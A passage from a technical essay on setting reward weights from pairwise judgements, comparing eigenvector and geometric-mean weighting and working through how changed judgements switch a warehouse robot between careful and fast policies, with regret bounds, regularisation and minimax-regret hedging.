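|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 1.958 | 2.000 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 3.631 | 3.710 |
| 1 to 4 | 7 | 6.522 | 6.664 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 1.855 | 1.855 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3.332 | 3.332 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | 1.796 | 1.796 |

The eigenvector gives the first criterion too little weight relative to every other criterion. This can be corrected without a trade-off, but no weight changes by more than about half a percentage point. The geometric-mean weights are not always closer to the judgements than the eigenvector weights. They make the first criterion 2.08 times as important as the second, which is further from the judgement of 2 than the eigenvector's 1.96.

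Bozóki and Csató report that, in samples of 50,000 random matrices of each size, the eigenvector was inefficient for about 10% of matrices with four, five or six options. The share then fell steadily and stayed below 1% from 17 options upwards. The eigenvector can be inefficient even when the matrix is arbitrarily close to consistent, but it is always efficient if changing one or two judgements would make the matrix consistent.

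A designer who finds the eigenvector weights inefficient could replace them with better ones, but there are usually many better sets and no obvious way to choose among them.

### Judgements from several people

A team designing a reward can combine its members' judgements in two ways. It can take the geometric mean of their answers to each question and compute weights from the combined matrix, or it can compute each member's weights and average those. If every step uses geometric means, both methods give the same weights.

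Eigenvector weights can rank one option first for each person but a different option first when their judgements are combined. Bozóki and Csató give an example with two people and five options. The first person judges option 1 to be twice as important as option 3, option 2 twice as important as option 4, and option 3 twice as important as option 5, and considers all other pairs equal. The second person gives the same answers with options 3 and 5 exchanged. For each person, the eigenvector weights put option 1 first, with 0.231 against 0.224 for option 2. In the combined matrix, option 2 comes first, with 0.231 against 0.227 for option 1. Geometric-mean weights tie options 1 and 2 in all three matrices.

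Csató (2017), in *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited*, shows that this problem follows from the difference between the usual and reversed eigenvectors. He uses a matrix of four options with a CR of about 0.06 and the judgements a_12 = 1, a_13 = 1, a_14 = 9, a_23 = 2, a_24 = 5 and a_34 = 9. Its eigenvector gives option 2 more weight than option 1 (0.350 against 0.324).

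Now suppose that a second person disagrees with the first about everything, giving the reciprocal of every answer. The second person's eigenvector weights still put option 2 ahead of option 1, by 0.0905 to 0.0886, so any sensible average of the two sets of weights favours option 2. But the two people's judgements cancel in the combined matrix, which consists entirely of ones and gives all four options equal weights.

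These conflicts cannot occur with three options or fewer. Bozóki and Csató note that nobody has yet examined how often such conflicts occur with four or more. In both examples, the options that change order have similar weights, so choosing the wrong one would probably make little practical difference.

### How much the choice matters in practice

These objections show that the geometric mean behaves more predictably than the eigenvector, but not that its weights are steadier when a judgement changes. When the judgements are nearly consistent, both methods' weights change in almost the same way. Raising a_12 from 2 to 3 in the matrix of four criteria changed the eigenvector weights slightly less than the geometric-mean weights.

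Mazurek and colleagues (2021) compared the sensitivity of the eigenvector method, the geometric-mean method and the Best-Worst Method in a Monte Carlo simulation, changing one judgement at a time. In the Best-Worst Method, the decision-maker picks the most and the least important criterion and compares only these two with the rest. This takes 2n − 3 judgements for n criteria, or 13 for eight criteria, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

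Eigenvector and geometric-mean weights mostly did not differ significantly in how far they moved or how often their order changed. Weights from the Best-Worst Method were significantly more sensitive and more likely to change order at every size tested, even after adjusting for the method's smaller number of comparisons. A designer who wants steadier weights therefore has more reason to avoid the Best-Worst Method than to worry about choosing between the other two.

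In a simulation by Crawford and Williams (1985), the geometric mean preserved the true order slightly better than the eigenvector when judgements contained random errors.

Furtado and Johnson found a clearer difference when they tested for pair reversals, in which the weights rank two options in the opposite order to the direct judgement. They generated 50,000 random matrices of each size and calculated the share of pairs that each method reversed.

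| Options | Eigenvector | Geometric mean | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 27.6% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 34.0% | 30.7% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 36.8% | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 42.4% | 37.1% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The geometric mean reverses fewer pairs than the eigenvector at every size above three. Even with random weights on the matrix columns, the geometric mean does better than the eigenvector, with 31.7% for five options. One likely reason is that adding ratios gives a few extreme judgements too much influence.

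But these matrices don't resemble a careful designer's answers. Each judgement is the ratio of two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so there are no underlying weights to recover. Their average CR is above 0.5 at every size, by the misfit formula from the section on consistency. With 25 options, the eigenvector's order agrees with the direct judgements only slightly more often than chance. The 10% rate of inefficient eigenvectors comes from matrices generated the same way, so it is also a poor guide to how often a designer would meet the problem. Furtado and Johnson argue that closeness to consistency doesn't matter for their purpose, because nearly consistent judgements can still contain circles of preference. That is true of individual matrices, but it doesn't make the percentages representative of matrices built from real judgements.

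For four or more goals, the geometric mean is still the better default. It is easier to compute, and it avoids all the problems described here and the rare cases in which raising a judgement lowers a weight. But it cannot compensate for an uncertain judgement. In the matrix of four criteria, switching from the eigenvector to the geometric mean changes the largest weight by 1.5 percentage points, while raising a_12 from 2 to 3 changes the eigenvector's largest weight by 3.8 points.

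## How changed weights change what the agent does

The changes in the weights found so far are mostly a few percentage points. Their effect on the robot's behaviour depends on the policies available to it. One policy can remain the best over a wide range of weights, until their ratio reaches a particular value and another policy becomes the best.

### Where one policy replaces another

For a policy π, let J1(π), J2(π) and J3(π) be its component returns for safety, speed and energy. Its value under the weights w is

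V(π, w) = w1·J1(π) + w2·J2(π) + w3·J3(π)

The value of any one policy is a linear function of the weights. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so the designer needs to consider only a finite list of policies. With ten states and four actions, the list has 4^10 policies, or about a million. The best achievable value, V*(w), is the largest value of any policy on the list.

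V* is piecewise linear, because within each region of weights a single policy's linear function is the largest. It is also convex. Halfway between two sets of weights, any policy's value is the average of its values at the two ends. Each of those values is at most V* at the same end, so V* at the midpoint is at most the average of V* at the two ends.

One policy beats another when the weighted sum of the differences in their component returns is positive. This condition divides the space of weights along a flat boundary, so the region where a given policy is best has flat sides. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* uses the same geometry to narrow down the weights, since each human preference between two trajectories rules out those on one side of a plane. A point on the boundary between two regions is a switching point. The two policies are equally good there, so V* is continuous.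 Its slopes are the component returns of the best policy, which change abruptly at the switching point and give V* a kink.

Suppose the robot has only two policies worth considering. The careful policy has component returns of 0.95 for safety, 0.40 for speed and 0.50 for energy. The fast policy has 0.75, 0.90 and 0.50. The careful policy returns 0.20 more for safety and 0.50 less for speed, so the two tie when the safety weight is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 times the speed weight. If the designer's other two answers remain 5 and 2, they tie when the designer judges safety to be exactly 2.5 times as important as speed.

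| Safety against speed | Weights | Value of careful | Value of fast | Best policy | Safety return | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.595, 0.276, 0.128 | 0.740 | 0.759 | Fast | 0.75 | 0.0053 |
| 2.5 | 0.625, 0.250, 0.125 | 0.756 | 0.756 | Tie | 0.75 or 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.648, 0.230, 0.122 | 0.769 | 0.754 | Careful | 0.95 | 0.0036 |

At a judgement of 3, the careful policy leads by 0.015, and at 2, the fast policy leads by 0.019. Lowering the judgement from 3 to 2 reduces the safety weight by only 0.053, but the safety return drops by 0.20. Raising the judgement from 3 to 9 moves the safety weight more than twice as far, to 0.769, but does not change the robot's behaviour.

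Checking the consistency ratio (CR) would not reveal the switch. The CR is close to zero in every row, and exactly zero at the switching point, because 2.5 × 2 = 5. The harmless judgement of 9, however, has a CR of 0.18 and fails the usual check.

Changing the judgement of speed against energy can also cause the switch, even though the two policies have the same energy return. If the designer raises that judgement from 2 to 3 and leaves safety against speed at 3, the ratio of the safety weight to the speed weight falls to 2.47, and the fast policy wins by 0.002. If all three judgements have independent, normally distributed log-errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 23% of designers with the same views as this one would end up with the fast policy.

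The best policy does at least change in a sensible direction. Let J and J′ be the component returns of the best policies for the weights w and w′. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weights, so w·J ≥ w·J′ and w′·J′ ≥ w′·J. Adding the two inequalities gives

(w′ − w)·(J′ − J) ≥ 0

If w′ differs from w only by a larger weight on one component, the return for that component cannot fall, even if all the weights are then rescaled together. A designer who raises only the weight on safety therefore never gets a less safe robot, provided that training finds the best policy.

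### The cost of using the wrong weights

Let w be the right weights and ŵ the weights the designer actually used. Let π be the best policy for w, and π̂ the best policy for ŵ. The regret is the value lost by following π̂, measured with the right weights:

regret = w·J(π) − w·J(π̂) = (w − ŵ)·(J(π) − J(π̂)) + ŵ·(J(π) − J(π̂))

The last term is zero or negative, because no policy beats π̂ under ŵ. Let G be the largest difference in any one component return between two policies. Then

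regret ≤ (|w1 − ŵ1| + |w2 − ŵ2| + |w3 − ŵ3|)·G

Suppose the right judgement of safety against speed is 2 and the designer writes 3. The absolute weight errors add up to 0.106, and G, the difference in speed, is 0.50, so the regret is at most 0.106 × 0.50 = 0.053. The actual regret is 0.019, which is how much better the robot would have done with the fast policy.

The bound can also start from the judgements. The earlier limit of D/4 on the change in a single weight, where D is the largest change in any log-ratio, also applies to the combined weight of several criteria. The weights that rise therefore gain at most D/4 in total, and the others lose the same amount, so the absolute changes add up to at most D/2. For a log-change of t in one judgement, D is 2t/n, which gives

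regret ≤ t·G/n

For the robot, this limit is 0.405 × 0.50/3 = 0.068. If every judgement may be wrong by up to t, the limit is t·G·(n − 1)/n. Both limits are exact for geometric-mean weights, and for eigenvector weights with three criteria.

One component can change a lot even when the regret is small. In the example, the weighted value hardly changes because a large gain in speed offsets the loss in safety. If the safety return were the chance of finishing a shift without a collision, the share of shifts with a collision would rise from 5% to 25%. The regret would also be 0.015 if the right judgement were 3 and the designer had written 2.

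A designer who finds that result unacceptable has a requirement that the weights do not capture, such as a maximum rate of collisions. The regret bound does not guarantee that the policy meets this requirement, because it measures loss using the same trade-offs that made the two policies nearly equal.

### Compromises that no weights select

The robot's behaviour changes so much partly because it has no intermediate policy. Suppose it also had a moderate policy with returns of 0.84 for safety, 0.72 for speed and 0.50 for energy. This policy would be best whenever the ratio of the safety weight to the speed weight was between 2.0 and 2.91. The judgements of 2 and 3 give ratios of 2.15 and 2.82, so the robot would use the moderate policy under both.

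With a speed return of 0.62 instead of 0.72, the moderate policy would never be the best, even though it would still be safer than the fast policy and faster than the careful one. On a graph of safety against speed, a straight line from the careful policy to the fast one passes through a speed of 0.675 at the moderate policy's safety of 0.84. Because 0.62 is less than that, at least one of the two extremes would beat the moderate policy for every set of positive weights. As the weights changed, the agent would switch directly from one extreme to the other.

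If a robot chose at random between the two extreme policies before each shift, taking the careful one 45% of the time, its safety would average 0.84 and its speed 0.675. Both averages are better than the moderate policy's, but each shift would still follow one of the extremes. A weighted sum gives the robot no reason to mix the policies, because every mixture scores the same as the two pure policies at the switching point and lower than the better one at any other weights.

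Constraints are an alternative to weights when one component has a natural minimum. For example, the designer can ask for the fastest policy with a safety return of at least 0.84, without stating an exchange rate between speed and safety. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) proposes a framework that uses constrained optimisation in this way to specify behaviour more directly. The designer then has to choose the threshold, and a small change in it can also replace one policy with another.

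When there are infinitely many policies, as with a robot that can drive at any speed, V* is still convex but may be curved. If the achievable combinations of safety and speed form a smooth curve that bulges outwards, the best speed changes gradually with the weights, but it still jumps wherever the curve bends inwards.

### The effect of a long horizon

Component returns sum rewards over time, so a small difference at each step can add up to a large difference in return. If one policy earns 0.01 more per step than another forever, the difference in return is 0.1 at a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 1 at 0.99. G grows in the same way, and the regret bound grows with it.

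A longer horizon can also move the switching point. Suppose a shortcut gives the robot a single extra unit of speed reward but wears its brakes, which reduces its safety reward by 0.02 units at every step from then on. The discounted loss is 0.02/(1 − γ), or 0.2 units at a γ of 0.9 and 2 units at 0.99. The robot should take the shortcut if the safety weight is less than 5 times the speed weight at a γ of 0.9, or less than half the speed weight at 0.99.

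Whether the designer's judgement is 2 or 3, the agent takes the shortcut at a discount factor of 0.9 and avoids it at 0.99. Here the discount factor, which the designer may have copied from another project, matters more than the judgement. If all the differences between two policies are spread over time in the same way, their switching point does not depend on the discount factor.

### Policies that change gradually

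Many learning algorithms reward the agent for keeping some randomness in its behaviour. They add the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness, multiplied by a constant called the temperature. If the careful policy leads the fast one by d, and the robot chooses it with probability p, the algorithm maximises

p·d + τ·H(p)

where τ is the temperature and H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) is the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = d/τ, or

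p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ))

This probability varies smoothly with d, and d varies smoothly with the weights, so the jump disappears. The temperature determines how gradual the change is.

| Temperature | Probability of careful, judgement 3 | Probability of careful, judgement 2 | Average safety, judgement 3 | Average safety, judgement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
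| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the robot's behaviour depends only weakly on the weights, so the change in judgement hardly affects average safety. But the robot also chooses the fast policy 46% of the time even when the designer's weights favour the careful one.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) develops this point for sequences of decisions, in a theoretical analysis of how rewards determine language models' policies. Without regularisation, the map from rewards to policies can be discontinuous. With an entropy bonus, the best policy is unique and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's long-term value. The paper proves that this policy is Lipschitz continuous in the reward, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the change in the reward.

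However, the constant can be very large. If new weights change the reward at each step by at most ε, the long-term values change by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the log-odds between any two actions by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)τ). For reward components between 0 and 1, lowering the robot's judgement from 3 to 2 gives ε = 0.053. At a temperature τ of 0.1 and a γ of 0.99, the log-odds could move by up to 106, which is enough to switch the agent from almost always choosing one action to almost always choosing another. The policy may therefore change abruptly in practice even though it is continuous in the weights.

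Language-model training often adds a penalty for Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The best policy then multiplies the reference odds by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference robot chooses the careful policy 90% of the time and β is 0.1, the trained robot chooses it 91% of the time at a judgement of 3 and 88% at 2. An entropy bonus is the case where the reference policy chooses all actions equally often. A KL penalty therefore helps most when the reference policy already behaves acceptably.

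Regularisation also changes the agent's objective. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), policies for a simulated pendulum succeeded more often under strong disturbances when they were trained at higher temperatures. As the temperature rose, the most likely actions became more conservative, which reduced return. Sometimes the agent learned to stand still, which would make a warehouse robot very safe but not very useful.

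### Units and ranges

A judgement that safety is three times as important as speed has no definite effect until the designer chooses the units. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* gives the example of a trip with a duration in seconds, a cost in dollars and a peak acceleration in metres per second squared. If duration changes from seconds to minutes, its values become 60 times smaller, and the same weight has one sixtieth of the effect. Multiplying a component by c is equivalent to multiplying its weight by c.

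Suppose the robot's programmer doubles all the speed numbers, so that the careful policy earns 0.80 for speed and the fast policy 1.80. The two policies now tie when the safety weight is 5 times the speed weight. The designer would have to judge safety 7.07 times as important as speed to reach that ratio. With the original judgement of 3, the robot now follows the fast policy.

Scaling every component from its worst to its best value removes the arbitrary units. "Three times as important" then means that going from the worst to the best safety is worth three times as much as going from the worst to the best speed. But the designer has to know which range is meant. If the range covers only the two policies, safety runs from 0.75 to 0.95 and speed from 0.40 to 0.90. Each policy is then best on one component and worst on the other, so the robot follows the careful policy whenever safety has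 the larger weight. Judgements of 2 and 3 would both lead to the careful policy, though a designer who knew these ranges might well have given different answers.

Rescaling the weights after computing them can also distort their ratios. *REMOR* applies min-max scaling to the weights fitted to human preferences, which moves the smallest to 0 and the largest to 1. For the robot, this would raise the ratio of safety to speed from 2.82 to 4.89 and remove energy from the reward. *REMOR* adds a small smoothing term so that no aspect disappears entirely. Dividing all the weights by their sum instead preserves their ratios.

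Even when reward components have fixed ranges, their weights may not reflect their influence on training. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. At equal weights, correctness can change the total reward by up to six times as much as format can. Each component's influence also depends on how much it varies among the model's responses, because the training algorithm, GRPO, scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average.

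An example in *SAW* has four responses scored on two components. All four score close to 1 on the first component, with random deviations of −0.03, +0.03, 0 and 0. Only the first response makes progress on the second component, scoring 0.04 while the others score 0. This puts it 0.03 above the average on that component, but its deviation on the first component cancels the gain exactly, so it receives no reinforcement. The second response receives the most, purely because of noise.

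Dividing each reward component by its standard deviation, as GDPO does, makes its units irrelevant, but it also magnifies noise in a component on which all the responses are already good. The *SAW* method instead weights each component by its standard deviation divided by its mean, recalculated for every batch. On a test of tool use, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.55% to 33.53% with GRPO, and from 33.82% to 34.02% with GDPO.

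These gains are small, and such methods complicate the meaning of a pairwise judgement. He, Bi and colleagues point out that a designer can multiply the automatic weights by fixed priorities. The amount of one goal that the agent gives up for another then varies from batch to batch, so the designer's ratio no longer fixes it.

### Experiments in which the weights hardly mattered

Several recent experiments varied reward weights, and most found that the weights could vary widely with little effect on the main result. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), simulated people learned to control an arm in tasks from human-computer interaction research. In a choice reaction task, every weight from 0.5 to 100 on the bonus for success gave 100% accuracy when the reward contained no penalty for muscular effort. Larger bonuses only slowed training.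 When the reward included an effort penalty, weighting it too heavily made the simulated person fail the task. This matches the theory, which predicts that behaviour stays constant over a wide range of weights and changes once the weights leave that range.

Changing reward weights can alter an agent's behaviour even when its main score stays stable. *ProSR* (2026) describes training a vision-language model to reason about space, with two extra reward terms for the quality of its reasoning. Halving or doubling either weight from 0.10 left the average benchmark score between 68.5 and 69.3, but halving one of them raised LRR, a measure of reasoning problems, from 0.0017 to 0.0186. *MiniOpt* (2026) studies language models that solve optimisation problems. Changing the rewards for three kinds of outcome from 2, −1.5 and −2 to 2, 0 and −1 left accuracy almost the same, but the policy's entropy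 was lower throughout training, so the model concentrated on a narrower set of behaviours.

In *StarOR*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) changed the weights by much more than a change in one judgement would. Their system also turns descriptions of optimisation problems into programs. It rewards a candidate program for agreeing with the other candidates' answers, running, passing test cases and having a structure similar to the others. The weights, in that order, normally start at 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and later shift to 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Using the later weights from the start meant a total change of 0.8 in the early weights, compared with 0.106 for the robot. Accuracy fell from 32.5% to 31.3% on a difficult benchmark and stayed at 92.7% on an easy one.

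The drop on the difficult benchmark amounts to two of its 166 problems. This is about the size of the variation between runs, since the full system's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.25 points in a separate comparison. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the weights mattered, though it cannot rule out a small effect.

Training noise makes many weight studies hard to interpret. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) trained a controller for convection in a heated fluid three times, with identical weights and different random seeds, and its measure of heat transfer ranged from 1.834 to 2.111. A run with a smoothness weight of 0.005 gave 1.879, well inside that range. These weights belong to auxiliary terms in the training loss, but reward weights have the same problem. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains language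 models to use tools, varied three reward weights one at a time around 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and found that extreme values did worse, but it trained each setting only once and so has no baseline for noise.

Training noise also affects the judgement at which the robot switches policy. If training regularly ends 0.02 below the best achievable value, the robot may learn either policy at a judgement of 3, because the careful policy's value is only 0.015 higher. Different random seeds could then produce different policies from the same weights.

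The right weight can also depend on the algorithm's settings. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) reports experiments that steered an already trained robot policy with a weighted sum of objectives. A weight of 1 was best with a step size of 8, but its performance dropped to 55.6% with a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but performed worse at the smallest. At very large weights, the success rate looked good again only because the robot had stopped following the stated preference.

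### An experiment in which more weight meant a lower score

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) found much larger effects. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it obeys the rules of the notation), readability, and semantic similarity to a reference diagram. One set of rewards weighted the three scores equally, and three others each gave one score a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2. An invalid diagram received −1.

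The eigenvector method gives exactly these weights if a designer judges one goal three times as important as each of the other two, and those two equally important. These judgements are perfectly consistent, as are the ones that give equal weights, where every pairwise judgement is 1.

With each reward, Rombach and colleagues trained both the original model and a version that had already learned from example diagrams. They tested the trained models on 105 new descriptions. The table shows the average syntax score of the valid diagrams, with the number of these in brackets.

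| Reward | Llama, after examples | Llama, original | Qwen, after examples | Qwen, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, first program | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) | 0.888 (101) | 0.875 (94) |
| Equal weights, second program | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) | 0.876 (101) | 0.895 (87) |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 (82) | 0.769 (26) | 0.881 (99) | 0.898 (90) |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 (82) | 0.836 (83) | 0.812 (102) | 0.869 (88) |
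| 60% on semantics | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) | 0.816 (92) | 0.928 (96) |

In the first column, putting 60% of the weight on syntax lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. This could not happen with an optimal agent, because giving a component more weight never lowers its return. Training failed to find the best policy, because the model trained with equal weights does better even when scored with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its valid diagrams average 0.861, compared with 0.684 for the model trained with those weights. Counting the invalid diagrams widens the gap.

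The drop is therefore a training failure rather than a switching point. Rombach and colleagues suggest that a heavily weighted reward ranks the candidate diagrams mostly by one score. If the candidates hardly differ in that score, the ranking is mostly noise. The model then settled on a narrow set of poor diagrams.

They recommend equal weights as the default, but the evidence for this is weaker than the first column suggests. The two equal-weight rewards are mathematically identical and differ only in the program that calculates them, yet they gave syntax scores of 0.926 and 0.869 in the first column, and 0.664 and 0.839 in the second. In the second column, the syntax-weighted reward also beats the first equal-weight reward. The significance tests compare scores across the 105 descriptions, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

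Qwen's results after examples are more like those of the robot's two policies. Putting 60% of the weight on readability raised the readability score from 0.923 to 0.946, as intended, but lowered the syntax score from 0.888 to 0.812. Among valid diagrams, each of the two models scores higher than the other on its own reward, by 0.009 for equal weights and 0.004 for the readability weights. Both margins are many times smaller than the drop in the syntax score, and one more invalid diagram among the 105 could reverse them.

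Without the penalty for invalid diagrams, Qwen unexpectedly produced almost the same simple diagram for every description. Readability rose to 0.964 and syntax fell to 0.750, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty preserved variety, because different processes need different diagrams to be valid. Removing the penalty made no significant difference to Llama after examples.

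### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have changed a single pairwise judgement, recalculated the weights and retrained the agent. He and colleagues used only one set of weights for their textile agent. *REMOR* compares human-aligned weights with uniform ones, and Yang and colleagues also compared sets of weights, but the differences in both studies are far larger than one uncertain judgement would cause.

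Rombach and colleagues tested only the ratio 3:1:1, and acknowledge that milder differences might not fail in the same way. Their two identical rewards show that a designer who wanted to know what happens when a judgement falls from 3 to 2 would have to train several agents at each value, and compare each component's return as well as the weighted total.

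## Choosing a policy when the judgements are uncertain

A designer who cannot decide whether safety matters two or three times as much as speed still has to choose a policy for the robot. Many such doubts do not affect the robot's behaviour, so it is worth checking which ones do before trying to resolve them.

### Finding the judgements that decide the policy

The check has five steps:

1. Write down a plausible range for each judgement.
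2. Estimate every component return of the current policy and of its rivals.
3. Move one judgement at a time across its range, recompute the weights, and note where another policy becomes the best.
4. Move all the judgements together, in the directions that most favour a rival.
5. Report which ranges contain a switching point, and how much each component return would change there.

The table applies this to the robot, which currently uses the careful policy, on the assumption that each answer may be one step off. The last column shows how often the fast policy is best at the judgement's low, middle and high values, counted across all 27 combinations of whole-number answers.

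| Judgement | Answer | Plausible range | Policy switches at | Fast policy best (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against speed | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 6, 2 and 0 out of 9 |
| Safety against energy | 5 | 4 to 6 | 3.47 | 3, 3 and 2 out of 9 |
| Speed against energy | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2.88 | 0, 3 and 5 out of 9 |

Changing the judgement of safety against energy cannot switch the policy by itself, but changing either of the other two judgements can. If all three judgements are wrong in the worst directions, the policy switches when each is off by a factor of only 1.10.

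We can also estimate each judgement's influence without a search. Let d_i be the current policy's return on component i minus the rival's. By the averaging rule, a log-change of t in a_ij changes the current policy's lead, before rescaling, by about

(t/n)·(w_i·d_i − w_j·d_j)

For the careful policy against the fast one, d is 0.20 for safety, −0.50 for speed and 0 for energy. The expression in the second pair of brackets is 0.244 for safety against speed, 0.130 for safety against energy and −0.115 for speed against energy. The designer should reconsider safety against speed first, since that judgement has about twice the influence of either of the others.

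The fast policy is best in 8 of the 27 combinations, or 30%. With more judgements, the designer can draw random combinations instead of trying them all. The 30% share depends on the assumed errors (the log-normal errors used earlier gave 23%), and it does not measure how much a wrong choice would lose. In the worst combination, with answers of 2, 4 and 3, the careful policy loses 0.048.

The check can miss a switch if the designer overlooks a rival policy. Retraining with other weights helps, and a few runs can cover a region of weights if it has flat sides, such as the region where every weight ratio stays within given limits. If one policy is best at every corner of the region, it is best everywhere inside. Any weights w inside the region are an average of the corners, and V* is convex, so V*(w) is at most the same average of the best values at the corners, which is the policy's own value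 at w. By the same argument, a policy within ε of the best at every corner is within ε of the best throughout. But if training fails to find the best policy at a corner, the current policy will look better than it is.

### Hedging between judgements

Suppose the designer can narrow the judgement of safety against speed only to 2 or 3. The careful policy leads by 0.015 if the right judgement is 3 and trails by 0.019 if it is 2. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses the minimax-regret criterion for uncertain rewards, which selects the policy whose largest regret over all plausible rewards is smallest.

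If the robot follows the careful policy with probability p, its expected regret is 0.015·(1 − p) if the judgement is 3 and 0.019·p if it is 2. The worst-case regret is smallest when the two are equal, which gives p = 0.015/(0.015 + 0.019) = 0.44.

| Choice | Regret if 3 is right | Regret if 2 is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Always fast | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |
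| Careful with probability 0.44 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| One compromise policy | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The compromise in the last row has returns of 0.84 for safety, 0.66 for speed and 0.50 for energy. As with the slower of the two moderate policies described earlier, no positive weights make it the best policy, but its worst-case regret is lower than that of either the careful or the fast policy. A designer who only retrains the agent with different weights will not find such a policy.

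Choosing a policy at random is hard to defend when people can get hurt. With the collision rates assumed earlier (5% of careful shifts and 25% of fast ones), the mixture has collisions in 16% of shifts. The limit of 0.008 holds only on average, and people on a fast shift face, by chance, five times the risk of those on a careful one. The coin toss also replaces a decision that somebody could make, since the doubt is about what the designer wants, not how the warehouse works. These objections carry less weight when only time or energy is at stake.

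A designer who can assign a probability to each judgement does not need to randomise. The careful policy has the lower expected regret whenever the probability that 3 is the right judgement exceeds 56%.

If the designer can neither randomise nor assign probabilities, a worst-case rule can favour the less safe policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a rule for deciding whether to give a treatment whose effect lies in a known interval. If the interval includes zero, minimax regret calls for randomising. If the decision has to be deterministic, the rule is to treat when the two ends of the interval add up to more than zero. For the robot, the careful policy's lead lies between −0.019 and 0.015. These add up to −0.004, so the rule selects the fast policy, even though the designer's original answer was 3.

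These results depend on the ends of the range. If the judgement could be as high as 4, the careful policy's lead could reach 0.037. The robot would then be careful in 66% of shifts instead of 44%, and the deterministic rule would select the careful policy. Hedging makes the policy depend less on one answer and more on the range the designer considers plausible.

An older criterion, maximin, selects the policy with the highest value in the worst case. Regan and Boutilier find it too conservative, and its choice can also depend on a return that both policies share. For the robot, maximin leads to the careful policy in 16% of shifts. If both policies earned 0.90 for energy instead of 0.50, this figure would rise to 23%, even though the difference between the policies would be the same. Regret compares policies under the same weights, so a shared return cancels out.

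To compute the minimax-regret policy, Regan and Boutilier describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. They find the best policy against a short list of possible rewards, add the reward under which that policy has the most regret, and repeat until no reward makes the result worse. Finding the worst reward is the slow part. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Kim, 2012) looks for faster methods because the problem is intractable in general. Finding the worst reward is much easier with three weights. Regret is convex in the weights, so the largest regret in a region with flat sides occurs at a corner, and such a region has few corners.

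### Preparing policies in advance

If someone might settle the judgement before the robot starts work, the designer can prepare both policies. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study a similar case, where a planner has a list of possible environments and learns which one is real shortly before deployment. Their algorithm chooses k policies to minimize the worst-case regret, given that the planner will use the best of them for the real environment. Across six kinds of test problem, the largest drop in regret always came from preparing two policies instead of one. In two of the six, the second policy eliminated the regret.

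They keep k small because people may have to validate, approve or practise each policy, which would also be true of a warehouse robot. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for one policy, so no known algorithm can solve every large case quickly. However, their proof relies on environments that respond differently to the same actions. Changing the weights affects only the reward, so the proof does not show that choosing among weights is equally hard.

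A more ambitious approach is to prepare a coverage set for weighted sums, which is a list of policies that includes a best one for any weights. For the robot, this set consists of the careful and fast policies. When a judgement changes, the designer recomputes the weights and looks up the best policy without retraining. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, recommend preparing such alternatives because people change their minds, and because engineers who tune a single reward by trial and error see only a few of the possible trade-offs. With a coverage set, decision-makers can instead compare the policies' component returns and choose one.

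Separate returns also make a policy easier to question. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks a vase. With a single value for each action, the robot can report only that swerving would have reduced that value by 3.451. With separate values, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%, and the owner can then dispute either the estimate or the priority. Hayes and colleagues also point out that changing policy sometimes has a cost, such as cancelled orders and new training in military purchasing.

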